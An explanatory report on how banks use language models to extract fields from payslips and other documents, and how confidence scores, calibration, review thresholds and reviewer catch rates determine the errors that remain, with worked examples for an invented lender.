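# Human checking of machine-extracted data in banks: confidence thresholds, review design and automation bias

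## How banks extract data from documents and where people check it

A bank that lends money or opens an account has to establish facts about its customer, such as income, identity, existing debts or the ownership of a company. Most of these facts come from documents such as payslips, bank statements, tax forms, passports and company accounts. The bank's systems cannot use them until a person or a program has converted them into structured data. Each item the bank needs from a document, such as gross monthly income or date of birth, is called a *field*. To read the documents, banks increasingly use language models that accept images, and have employees check some or all of the results.

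People need to check extracted data because models still make mistakes, and a wrong value in a database looks the same as a right one. Kumar (2026) argues in *Beyond Logprobs* that a silently wrong extraction is more dangerous than a visibly missing one. A blank income field makes somebody ask a question, which a plausible but wrong figure usually does not.

Clerks once typed all such values by hand, and software gradually took over. Early systems applied hand-written rules. Later ones used optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into characters, and passed those characters to a second model trained to find particular fields. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company SAP, reports that most mature commercial systems still work in these two stages, although the strongest image-reading models it tested did about as well without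 OCR. The newer models need no separate training for each form, but they make checking harder in one respect. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Singapore bank OCBC, points out that older extractors marked where on the page they found a value, while current models often return the value without a reliable location or score.

### One mortgage file, from upload to routing

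Suppose a mortgage applicant uploads a September payslip, three months of bank statements, a tax form and a scan of a passport. Software splits the upload into pages, straightens crooked scans and sorts the pages by type of document. The type determines which fields the model looks for and which tests apply afterwards. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the Canadian bank BMO that also drops documents from outside the relevant period, such as the past three months.

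The model then receives the page images and a list of fields with a short description of each. Jin and colleagues, who print their prompt in full, instruct the model to copy each value exactly as it appears on the page, give it a confidence from 0 to 100, and omit fields that the page lacks. They also explain amounts that are easy to confuse, such as totals before and after tax. For the payslip, the model might return gross pay as $4,200 with a confidence of 96 and net pay as $3,150 with a confidence of 95.

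That number is the *confidence score*, which should show how likely the value is to be correct. Some systems ask the model for it, and others compute it from separate evidence. *Calibration* is how closely the scores match actual accuracy. If they match, about 90% of the values scored 0.9 are correct. *Discrimination* is how well the scores rank correct values above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Scores can be well calibrated but fail to discriminate. If 98% of values are correct and the system scores every one of them 0.98, calibration is perfect, but reviewers can't use the scores to find the errors.

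Software next converts the printed text into a standard form. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical framework without test data, recommends storing both versions, such as "1.250,00 EUR" beside the decimal amount and the currency code. Reviewers can then tell whether the software misread the text or converted it wrongly. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports conversion errors in OCBC's customer files, where some documents state amounts in thousands or millions of rupiah and the system could mistake the magnitude.

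The next step is to apply *validation rules*, which are fixed tests that a value or set of values must pass. For example, the check digit on the passport must be correct, and gross pay minus deductions must equal net pay. *Reconciliation* compares the same fact across two or more documents or records, such as the net pay on the payslip and the salary credit on the bank statement. A failed test shows an inconsistency but not its cause. The model may have misread the payslip or, as Lonkar notes, the document itself may not add up.

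The lender sets a *threshold*, and any value that scores below it or fails a rule goes to the *review queue*. The remaining values form the *auto-approved tier*, which the lender uses without human review. Banks call skipping this review straight-through processing. *Coverage* is the share of values in the auto-approved tier.

Empty fields need separate handling. In *Building Human-in-the-Loop Review Workflows for Document AI*, the software vendor LandingAI recommends sending them to a missing-data process, reasoning that an empty result means the document lacks the field. That assumption seems unreliable, because a model can overlook a figure that is on the page, and the lender may then ask the customer for information it already has.

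### Where people check, and what for

A reviewer works through the queue first, correcting individual values before anyone relies on them. In the arrangement LandingAI describes, the screen shows the value, its confidence score and the part of the page it came from, and the reviewer confirms or corrects the value. This is *prefill verification*. Under *blind re-entry*, the reviewer types the value from the document without seeing the machine's version, and software compares the two.

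Lonkar distinguishes four results of a review: the reviewer corrects a wrong value, accepts a wrong value, changes a correct value, or escalates an unclear case. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong values shown to a reviewer that the reviewer detects. It falls when reviewers show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even with contrary evidence in view.

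For some entries, a bank may require *maker-checker*, in which one employee prepares the entry and another approves it. The underwriter comes next and may notice an income that does not fit the applicant's job, but the underwriter's task is to judge the loan application, often from a summary.

The last check happens after the decision. Staff re-examine a *quality control sample* of finished files in full to estimate the defect rate. *Quality assurance* re-checks the reviewers' work, usually also on a sample, to see whether the review process works. For most auto-approved values, sampling after the decision is the only time a person might compare them with the page. Jin and colleagues describe such sampling as mandatory, including for auto-approved cases, and propose using the audited values to keep the confidence score up to date.

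Some processes have no auto-approved tier. At OCBC, analysts confirm or correct every field extracted for know-your-customer checks, which establish who a bank's customers are. Han and colleagues call this review a regulatory requirement and use the analysts' corrections to improve the prompts.

In May, TD, another Canadian bank, announced a mortgage system that classifies the client's documents, extracts the key information, calculates income, tests the figures against selected policy requirements, searches for discrepancies and writes a summary memo for the underwriter (TD, 2026). According to *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026), the system also gathers missing documents. TD reports that the work up to the memo used to take 15 hours on average and now takes less than three minutes. It also says that results have become more accurate, but its announcement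 gives no error rate and does not explain who, if anyone, compares individual values with the page before the underwriter reads the memo. ING is piloting a mortgage assistant in the Netherlands and stresses that an employee makes the final decision on every application. That is a real safeguard, but it does not show how many of the underlying values the employee checks.

### Four kinds of error

Extracting data from the payslip can go wrong in four ways. The simplest is a misread character, where the model finds the right field but returns $4,700 instead of $4,200. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, includes an example in which a model returned a tax amount of 2.32 as 4.32.

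The model can also read a value correctly but take it from the wrong place. A September payslip usually prints the year-to-date total beside the amount for the month, so a model might read $37,800 correctly but record this total as the monthly amount. If it takes every amount from the year-to-date column, checking that gross pay less deductions equals net pay will not reveal the error. Jin and colleagues describe a model that returned the print date in the footer of a broadcaster's order confirmation as the date of issue, with a reported confidence of 0.995. One cause of such errors is the loss of layout. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) reports that values were attached to the wrong labels particularly on forms that software had converted to plain text, which removes the positions that link labels to values.

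A model can invent a value that appears nowhere on the document, or miss one that is there. Kumar's work suggests that designers partly trade one error for the other when they choose a prompt. He had the same model read each document twice, using a different prompt each time. When it had to give an answer for each field in turn, the model tended to make up plausible values for fields that were absent or ambiguous. When told to scan the page and list what it found, it tended to miss fields that did not stand out. Lonkar proposes that systems record whether a field is empty because the value is missing, illegible or not applicable, since each calls for a different response.

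There are few counts of these errors on bank documents. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 497 wrong fields on scanned medical assessment forms. Poor scans caused 23.9% of them, misread marks 19.5% and wrong rows 4.6%. Those forms consist largely of marked scores, so the proportions probably do not apply to payslips and bank statements.

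Whether an error is likely to recur matters a good deal for the design of checks. Errors caused by a document's layout tend to recur. A large employer gives all its staff the same design of payslip, so a model that wrongly takes the year's total from one is likely to do the same with the others. If the design lacks a field, the model may invent a value for it each time, and it may repeatedly miss a field in small print at the edge. Misreadings, such as a digit lost in a crease, repeat only when their cause does, as with a faulty scanner or an awkward typeface.

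Two observations by Jin and colleagues support this reasoning, although they did not count repeated errors across files. Many of the errors they saw were systematic, meaning the model gave the same wrong value each time they queried it. They also describe a bank's flow of documents as mostly recurring templates. Lonkar warns against treating documents from one template as independent trials when measuring error rates. A hundred payslips from one employer give less information about the overall error rate than a hundred from different employers.

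### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender receives 5,000 mortgage files a month with 40 fields each, or 200,000 values. The model gets 2% of them wrong, which is 4,000 errors. The 80% of values that meet the confidence threshold are approved automatically, and 0.5% of those are wrong. Reviewers check the other 20%, of which 8% are wrong, and catch 70% of those errors.

| Path | Values | Wrong before review | Caught | Still wrong | Share still wrong |
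|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approved | 160,000 | 800 | 0 | 800 | 0.5% |
| Reviewed | 40,000 | 3,200 | 2,240 | 960 | 2.4% |
| Total | 200,000 | 4,000 | 2,240 | 1,760 | 0.88% |

The *residual error rate* is the share of values still wrong after all checks. Leaving aside later corrections by underwriters or from samples, it is

residual error rate = a·e1 + (1 − a)·e2·(1 − k)

where a is coverage, e1 is the error rate among auto-approved values, e2 is the error rate in the review queue and k is the catch rate. For the invented lender this gives 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.0088, or 0.88%.

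More errors remain in the reviewed values than in the unreviewed ones, 960 against 800, and a reviewed value is almost five times as likely to be wrong. The threshold is working as intended, because it sends the doubtful values to people. But the lender would be mistaken to treat "reviewed by a person" as a mark of higher quality. If reviewers caught 75% of the errors sent to them, the two paths would release equal numbers of errors, and above that rate the unreviewed path would release more.

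By this formula, better review of the existing queue would remove more errors than review of everything. If reviewers caught 90% of errors instead of 70%, the residual rate would fall to 0.56%. If the lender abolished the auto-approved tier and had people review everything at the old catch rate, the residual rate would fall to 0.60%, with five times as many reviews. Even the 0.60% figure assumes that reviewers stay as alert when one value in fifty is wrong as they do when about one in twelve is wrong.

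The starting figures are round numbers, and 2% is somewhat optimistic. Han and colleagues measured error rates of 3.1% on payslips and 16% on financial statements with their best configuration, before analysts made any corrections.

The formula leaves out errors that reviewers introduce by changing correct values. If they changed one in 200 of the 36,800 correct values in the queue, they would add 184 errors and raise the residual rate to 0.97%. The formula also counts a wrong postcode and a wrong income equally, which is why Lonkar weights errors by the loss they cause. A rate per value doesn't show how many applicants are affected. If the 1,760 remaining errors fell independently across the 5,000 files, about 30% of files would contain at least one. If errors clustered in particular layouts, they would affect fewer files, with more errors in each.

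## Where confidence scores come from and how well they track errors

At the invented lender, the review queue holds a fifth of the values but four-fifths of the errors. That concentration comes entirely from the confidence score, and a real lender can't assume its own scores will work as well. Software can produce a score in at least five ways. In several published tests, the methods that needed the least computation were only somewhat better than chance at ranking wrong values below correct ones.

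### Five ways to produce a score

A language model writes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or a few digits. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software can record the probability of the token selected. Engineers usually take the logarithm of that probability, the *log-probability*, and average it over the tokens of a value. Suppose a model writes $4,200 as three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.999 and 0.80. The average log-probability is −0.078, which converts back to a score of about 0.92, so the average hides most of the doubt about the last token. The score also measures only how predictable the text was. A model that copies the year-to-date total instead of September's pay may give every digit a probability close to 1. Some suppliers do not release these probabilities, and Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring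 for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, had to leave them out for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

A simpler method is to ask the model for a score, as OCBC's prompt does. The model generates this score, which researchers call verbalized or stated confidence, the same way it generates the rest of its output. The method works with any model and takes almost no extra computation, but it doesn't ensure that the score matches the model's accuracy.

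A confidence score can also come from agreement across samples. Software runs the same extraction several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens, keeps the most common value and uses the share of runs that returned it as the score. If four of five runs return $4,200 and one returns $4,700, the score is 0.8. Five runs need five times as much computing as one, and Kumar points out that they allow only six different scores, which leaves few places to set a threshold.

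A lender can also use a model as a judge. The judge receives the document and the extracted value and rates whether the value is correct. It may be the same model that extracted the value, with a new prompt, or a different one.

The most elaborate method is to train a small statistical model, a *classifier*, on past extractions that people have marked as right or wrong. Its inputs can include all the scores above, the results of validation rules, and signals from the page, such as the sharpness of the image, the OCR software's confidence in the characters, and the position of the value. The classifier combines these into a single probability that the extraction is right. However, somebody has to label the training examples, and the classifier may do badly on documents unlike them.

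### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Software sorts the values into bands by score, finds the gap between the mean score and the share correct in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more values:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |s_b − y_b|

Here n_b is the number of values in band b, n is the total number of values, s_b is the mean score in the band and y_b is the share of its values that are correct. The following table shows the calculation for an invented set of 200 values.

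| Score band | Values | Mean score | Number correct | Share correct | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 160 | 0.97 | 144 | 0.90 | 0.80 × 0.07 = 0.056 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 |
| Below 0.7 | 10 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 |
| Total | 200 | | 171 | | ECE = 0.076 |

The scores miss the true accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, but this figure depends on how the scores are divided into bands. A single band for all 200 values would give 6.6 points, because the scores at the bottom are too low and cancel part of the excess at the top. For this reason, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the *Brier score* in *ConfidenceBench*. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where a correct value counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. But poor calibration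 and poor discrimination both raise the Brier score, so a lender can't tell from it alone which of them to fix.

AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct value has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The table has 171 correct values and 29 wrong ones, which make 4,959 pairs. If every value has the mean score of its band, the correct value scores higher in 1,956 pairs and ties in 2,517, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. Sixteen of the 29 errors are in the top band and would be approved at a threshold of 0.9.

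Replacing each score with the actual accuracy of its band, so that 0.97 becomes 0.90, 0.80 becomes 0.70 and 0.50 becomes 0.60, reduces ECE to zero. AUROC stays at 0.65 because the order of the values has not changed. A lender with some labelled values can therefore fix calibration with simple arithmetic, but improving the ranking requires better information about each value.

How well the scores rank errors strongly affects the invented lender's residual error rate. If the scores of correct and wrong values follow two bell curves of equal width, the lender needs an AUROC of about 0.89 to place 80% of the errors in a queue of 20% of the values. With an AUROC of 0.70, the queue would hold only about 45% of the errors. About 2,200 errors would enter the auto-approved tier instead of 800, and the residual error rate would rise from 0.88% to about 1.4%, with no change in the reviewers' workload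 or catch rate.

### A comparison on invoices

Kumar, who works at the software vendor Perfios, tested several kinds of confidence score on the same documents in June 2026. GPT-4o extracted values from DocILE, a public collection of real business invoices with 55 kinds of field, and about 27% of those values were wrong. Kumar trained his classifiers on 1,072 values and tested them on 267.

His full system, ExtractConf, combines 40 signals. Some come from reading each document twice with different prompts and comparing the extracted values, the words reported near each value and the positions of those words on the page. Others describe the token probabilities, OCR confidence, image sharpness and field type.

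| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 |
| Agreement of five samples | 0.744 | 0.075 |
| Classifier using token probabilities | 0.880 | 0.180 |
| Classifier using OCR signals | 0.896 | 0.197 |
| ExtractConf, all signals | 0.928 | 0.199 |
| ExtractConf, recalibrated | 0.926 | 0.034 |

A threshold of 0.5 on either average log-probability or stated confidence approved every value, including the wrong ones. Agreement across five samples was better calibrated than the full classifier but much worse at separating correct values from wrong ones. After recalibration, the classifier was also the best calibrated, and it separated correct from wrong values almost as well as before.

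The OCR result seems to be weak evidence for Kumar's conclusion that errors come from the document and not from the model. OCR signals scored 0.896, far above the 0.705 for the plain average of log-probabilities, but a classifier trained on detailed statistics of the same token probabilities, such as the lowest one in each value, reached 0.880. With 267 test values, chance could easily produce the 0.016 gap between OCR and this classifier. Most of the improvement over the plain average appears to come from training a classifier at all. A lender whose model provides token probabilities might get much of the benefit without OCR, although it would still need labelled examples to train the classifier.

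The second reading raised AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928. It also cut the area under the risk–coverage curve by a third. This area is roughly the average error rate among approved values as coverage goes from low to high, so reducing it may matter more than the AUROC gain to a lender that approves many values.

In the study, 99.1% of the top-scoring 80% of values were correct. That 80% is only about 214 values, two of which were wrong, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to a little over 3%. For the invented lender, which approves 160,000 values a month, that would mean anywhere from fewer than 200 errors a month to more than 5,000. The study also covers only English-language documents and one model, which is now old, and its author's employer sells document software.

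Kumar then applied the trained classifier to 828 values from shop receipts. AUROC fell to 0.858, which is still useful. ECE was 0.237, but recalibrating the scores on labelled receipts reduced it to 0.025.

A larger study with a newer extractor is less encouraging about unfamiliar documents. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), all at the vendor Quantiphi, extracted values with Gemini 3 Flash and used a small open-weight model to locate each value on the page. A classifier trained on the small model's token probabilities predicted whether a value was correct with an AUROC of 0.730. Adding the small model's internal states, the numbers it computes while producing its output, raised this to 0.914. The best version, which used every signal and trained the small model further, reached 0.940 on familiar kinds of document but 0.611 and 0.783 on two unfamiliar kinds of form.

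They also scored the location of each value separately, since a correct value may come with the wrong box on the page. On the unfamiliar forms, about 120 labelled fields raised the AUROC of that location score from 0.641 to 0.905 in one case and from 0.675 to 0.829 in the other. AUROC and ECE can be misleading, however. Before further training, the small model located only about 2% of fields correctly on one set of forms and would have approved 1%. Its location score still had an excellent AUROC of 0.980 and ECE of 0.006, because it gave nearly every field a low score.

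### Errors with high scores

Bad scans cause one kind of confident error. Kumar notes that a strong language model can turn unreadable characters into fluent text and assign high probabilities to every token. Those probabilities describe the model's text and don't measure how legible the page was. OCR confidence and image sharpness are useful because they come from the page itself.

Legibility doesn't help detect errors in which the model reads a clearly printed number from the wrong column. Harikrishnan and colleagues found that the AUROC of their scores was 0.05 to 0.13 lower for fields that had a similar field beside them in the list. Payslips have many such fields, such as gross pay, net pay, taxable pay and the yearly total of each.

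Repeated sampling misses an error when the model returns the same wrong value every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples for each of a set of trivia and science questions, and separated the errors that varied between samples from those that did not. A measure of disagreement between samples detected the varying errors with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but the constant errors with AUROCs of only 0.36 to 0.54, which is roughly chance or worse. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many constant errors.

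Those models are older and answered questions without reading documents, but Jin and colleagues saw repeated errors of the same kind. In their tests at OCBC on invoices and order forms, stated confidence and five-sample agreement reached AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.74.

Scores may also bunch near the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models trained to follow instructions state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. If 90% of values have the same score, a threshold can only approve that whole group or send it all to reviewers.

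A missed value may have no confidence score. OCBC's prompt, for example, has the model omit absent fields, so a deduction it overlooks produces no output to score. Harikrishnan and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their system, which accepts the extractor's decision that a field is absent and does not predict whether that decision is right. A lender can at least require the model to return "not found" for any field it does not find, which provides an output to score.

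### Using a different model as judge

Different models tend to make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B constantly made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B constantly got wrong. They trained classifiers on the internal states of the model that gave the answer. Adding the internal states of a second model reading the same answer improved detection of constant errors in every test. A larger model from another family helped most in their comparison.

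A bank that reaches its models through a supplier's service usually can't read internal states, but it can ask a second model for ratings. Goh and Mueller, of the software company Cleanlab, built a scoring method called CONSTRUCT on this idea. It sends five requests to the judge at the same time, of three kinds:

- Rate the whole output.
- Rate every field separately within one response.
- List the fields that look wrong, then rate the whole output. The software gives 0.1 to each listed field and 0.9 to the rest.

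A field's final score is the plain average of its ratings. To score the whole document, the software combines the field ratings by a harmonic mean, then averages the result with the judge's ratings of the whole output. A single low rating pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. If three fields have ratings of 0.95 and one has 0.05, their ordinary average is 0.73 but their harmonic mean is 0.17. The harmonic mean suits a mortgage file, where one wrong income matters even if every other field is right.

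CONSTRUCT also scores empty fields. In one example, the extractor missed a company called Crestview, and CONSTRUCT gave the empty company field a score of 0.05.

Goh and Mueller had GPT-4.1-mini judge the output of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four datasets. CONSTRUCT ranked wrong fields better than a judge that rated all fields in one request, and better than a judge that made a separate request for each field, which would take 40 requests for one of the invented lender's files. So a fairly small, cheap model could find errors in the output of stronger ones.

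These ratings are also stated confidence, but they come from a judge that answers several different questions. The poor results for stated confidence on invoices may therefore depend partly on how researchers ask for it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. A lender that uses one model both to extract values and to judge them might do better to present each value as someone else's work.

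The main weakness of the CONSTRUCT tests for a bank's purposes is that they used only text inputs, with no page images or smudged scans. If OCR software misreads a digit on a payslip and the judge receives only the OCR text, the wrong value will match that text. Cleanlab also has a commercial interest in the result.

Goh and Mueller built or corrected their datasets because the answer key of every public dataset they examined contained many errors. Such errors can make a correct extraction count as a confident mistake, so AUROC figures from other public datasets may understate how well some confidence scores separate correct extractions from wrong ones.

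### How training changes calibration

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This training rewards probabilities that match how often each token occurs, and the resulting models are generally well calibrated. Developers then train them to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and solve problems with checkable solutions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews research that found this later training significantly worsens calibration.

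Incentives are part of the explanation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. The reward models that developers use in place of human raters add to the problem because they often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not the answers are right.

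Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers seems to worsen calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured ECE above 0.3 for all the models it tested on mathematics, and found that overconfidence grew during this kind of training. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), training on examples of good answers gave an average AUROC of 0.879 and an ECE of 0.034, compared with 0.135 after reinforcement learning. The same training also restored calibration in Qwen3 models that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

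Another remedy is to change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and add a Brier score to the usual reward for being correct:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take a model that is right 60% of the time. If it always states a confidence of 1, it loses 0.40 on average through the second term. If it states 0.6, it loses 0.24, and no other number gives a smaller loss. Damani and colleagues report much better calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a similar result, in which most of a model's remaining errors carried low confidence after calibration training.

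A model can hold useful information about its own accuracy even when its stated confidence is unreliable. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal states, but the confidence the models stated followed a separate, almost unrelated pattern. This fits the large gain that Harikrishnan and colleagues got from using internal states. A bank can use the information in those states if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

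Most of this research uses questions and mathematics problems. It is reasonable to expect similar effects when models read payslips, but these experiments did not test that.

### Stated confidence in newer models

Newer models differ widely in how well their confidence tracks their errors. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 of them 200 private multiple-choice questions, some of which no model could be expected to answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best Brier score (lower is better), 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse.

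Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was by far the worst, at 0.367, and nearly all its confidence scores were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. It is one of the two models OCBC tested, so OCBC's weak results may partly reflect the choice of a small model. In every model family that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, the larger model of a generation had the better Brier score. This is a problem for banks, which have an obvious reason to choose small, cheap models for high-volume documents.

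Some of the more capable models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on question answering. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. Almost all its confidence scores fell between 90 and 100. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find.

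A model's stated confidence can be informative even on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open mathematical conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its estimates ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.714. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of whether models can judge a writer's age, found no useful signal in the stated confidence of five of six models. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a score of 95 was a better indication of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was right. A lender that changes its model should therefore not reuse the old threshold.

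The most favourable practical evidence comes from data annotation, which means labelling examples to train other models. Beck, Kemeter and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Integrating ChatGPT Into Satellite Image Annotation Workflows*, compared an expert's land-use labels with those of 15 other human and automated annotators, including GPT-4V. When they simulated having people label only the images with low certainty scores, total costs fell by more than half with little loss of quality. Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), which includes this study, identifies the model's self-reported uncertainty as one reason experts had less work. Another study in the thesis, closer to a bank's work, extracted greenhouse gas figures from companies' PDF reports and found that combining model output with non-experts' decisions greatly reduced the need for specialists.

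These savings are consistent with the weak AUROC figures. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the invented lender, a score with an AUROC of 0.70 still puts more than twice as many errors into the queue as a random selection of the same size. That may be enough for satellite images, because a training set can still be useful with some wrong labels. The same score would leave the lender with about 2,200 unreviewed errors a month, including some in the incomes it bases its loans on.

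## Choosing the threshold that sends a field to a reviewer

A confidence score ranks extracted values, and the lender must decide how far down the ranking to approve them automatically. A threshold that is too low lets wrong incomes into loan files without review, while one that is too high makes reviewers spend most of their time confirming correct values. The best threshold depends on the quality of the score, what an error costs, and how often reviewers catch errors.

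### The reject option

A classifier with a *reject option* can pass a case to a person instead of answering. Chow worked out the best rule for doing so in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and a rejection carries a loss of r. An answer that is correct with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer only when 1 − p is below r. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection that carries a fifth of the loss of an error. The classifier then answers whenever p exceeds 0.8, whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A score can therefore be inaccurate in places, as long as it puts each value on the right side of the cutoff.

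Chow assumed that the classifier has the true probabilities. Real systems have only estimates, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

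In an early test on handwritten digits from US zip codes, the neural network in LeCun (1989) had an error rate of 1% when it rejected about 9% of the digits. Banks had a larger use for the idea because their staff spent a great deal of time reading the amounts on cheques. According to LeCun (1998), an automatic reader was worth a bank's money if it read half of all cheques with less than 1% error and sent the other half to human operators. The following table compares that minimum with two systems that read the same 646 machine-printed business cheques. The last column is calculated from the others.

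| System | Read correctly | Rejected | Wrong | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's minimum | 50% | 49% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Earlier reader | 68% | 31% | 1% | 1.4% |
| New reader | 82% | 17% | 1% | 1.2% |

The new reader's improvement was almost entirely in coverage. Operators had to handle 17% of the cheques instead of 31%, while the share of wrong amounts stayed at 1%, or about six cheques. That 1% is a share of all cheques, whereas the bank's minimum standard allowed 2% errors among the cheques that no operator saw. A lender comparing systems therefore needs to know which denominator a supplier uses.

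LeCun also explains that raw scores were not comparable between cheques, so the system converted them into estimated probabilities before applying a threshold. Several US banks began using the reader in June 1996, and by 1998 it was reading millions of cheques a day.

### How coverage trades against error

The invented lender, with its 200,000 values a month, illustrates what each extra review achieves. The example again assumes that the scores of correct and wrong values follow two bell curves with an AUROC of 0.89, and that reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see.

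| Coverage | Values reviewed | Errors approved unseen | Error rate among approved | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 10,000 | 2,010 | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 20,000 | 1,400 | 0.78% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 40,000 | 800 | 0.50% | 0.88% |
| 50% | 100,000 | 170 | 0.17% | 0.66% |
| 0% | 200,000 | 0 | none approved | 0.60% |

The first 10,000 reviews remove about 1,400 errors, or one for every seven reviews. Cutting coverage from 80% to 50% adds 60,000 reviews and removes about another 440 errors, or one for every 140 reviews. The last 100,000 reviews remove only about 120 errors.

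Lonkar proves that coverage can never rise as the threshold rises, but notes that the error rate among approved values need not fall. If some errors have the highest scores, a higher threshold removes correct values from the approved tier and leaves those errors in it. The lender therefore has to measure on its own documents how coverage and the error rate change with the threshold.

Raw accuracy also limits how accurate the approved values can be, whatever confidence score is used. If 27% of values are wrong and the top-scoring 80% are approved, at least 8% of the approved values will be wrong even with a perfect ranking, because only 73% of all values are right. Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage on test data with this share of errors, which is arithmetically impossible. His abstract attributes the same 99.1% to the top band of confidence scores, which probably covered far less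 than 80% of values. Neither the published combination nor any error estimate derived from it is a reliable basis for a lender's plans.

### A rule based on cost

The lender can decide where to stop by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. Let p be the probability that a value is correct, k the catch rate, L the loss from an error that stays in the file and c the cost of one review. Approving the value without review has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. Reviewing it costs c, and an error then survives with probability 1 − k, so the total is c + (1 − p)(1 − k)L. Review is cheaper when

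(1 − p)·k·L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/(kL).

Suppose a review costs $0.20, which is 30 seconds of work at $24 an hour, and an error costs $50. If reviewers catch 70% of errors, the lender should review every value whose probability of being correct is below 0.994. If they catch only 35%, the cutoff falls to 0.989. Under the bell-curve assumption, the queue would shrink from 46% of values to 31%.

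If the catch rate is fixed, weak reviewers justify less review, since each review prevents less loss. But reviews and remaining errors together cost the lender with good reviewers about $86,000 a month and the lender with weak ones about $150,000, so the second lender has a strong reason to change how people review. Suppose a slower method doubles the cost of a review to $0.40 and the catch rate to 0.7. The cutoff stays at 0.989, because c and k affect it only through their ratio, and the queue stays the same size. The lender pays about $12,000 more for reviews each month and avoids about $62,000 in losses.

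Lonkar instead recommends review when p < 1 − r − c/L, where r is the probability that a value is still wrong after review. This matches the rule above if r equals (1 − p)(1 − k), but a lender could easily use a single average for r. At the invented lender, 2.4% of reviewed values are still wrong, and using that figure would lower the cutoff from 0.994 to 0.972. The average overstates the risk for a value that was almost certainly right to begin with, because it comes from a queue full of doubtful values.

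Reviewers also change correct values by mistake. If they do so with probability f, and such a mistake costs as much as any other error, each review carries an extra expected loss of p·f·L. The cutoff becomes

p < (k − c/L) / (k + f).

If reviewers wrongly change one in every 200 correct values, the cutoff at a catch rate of 0.7 falls from 0.994 to 0.987. Wrong changes then cost an average of about $0.25 per review, more than the reviewer's time. Even if reviews were free, they would do more harm than good for values with confidence above 0.993.

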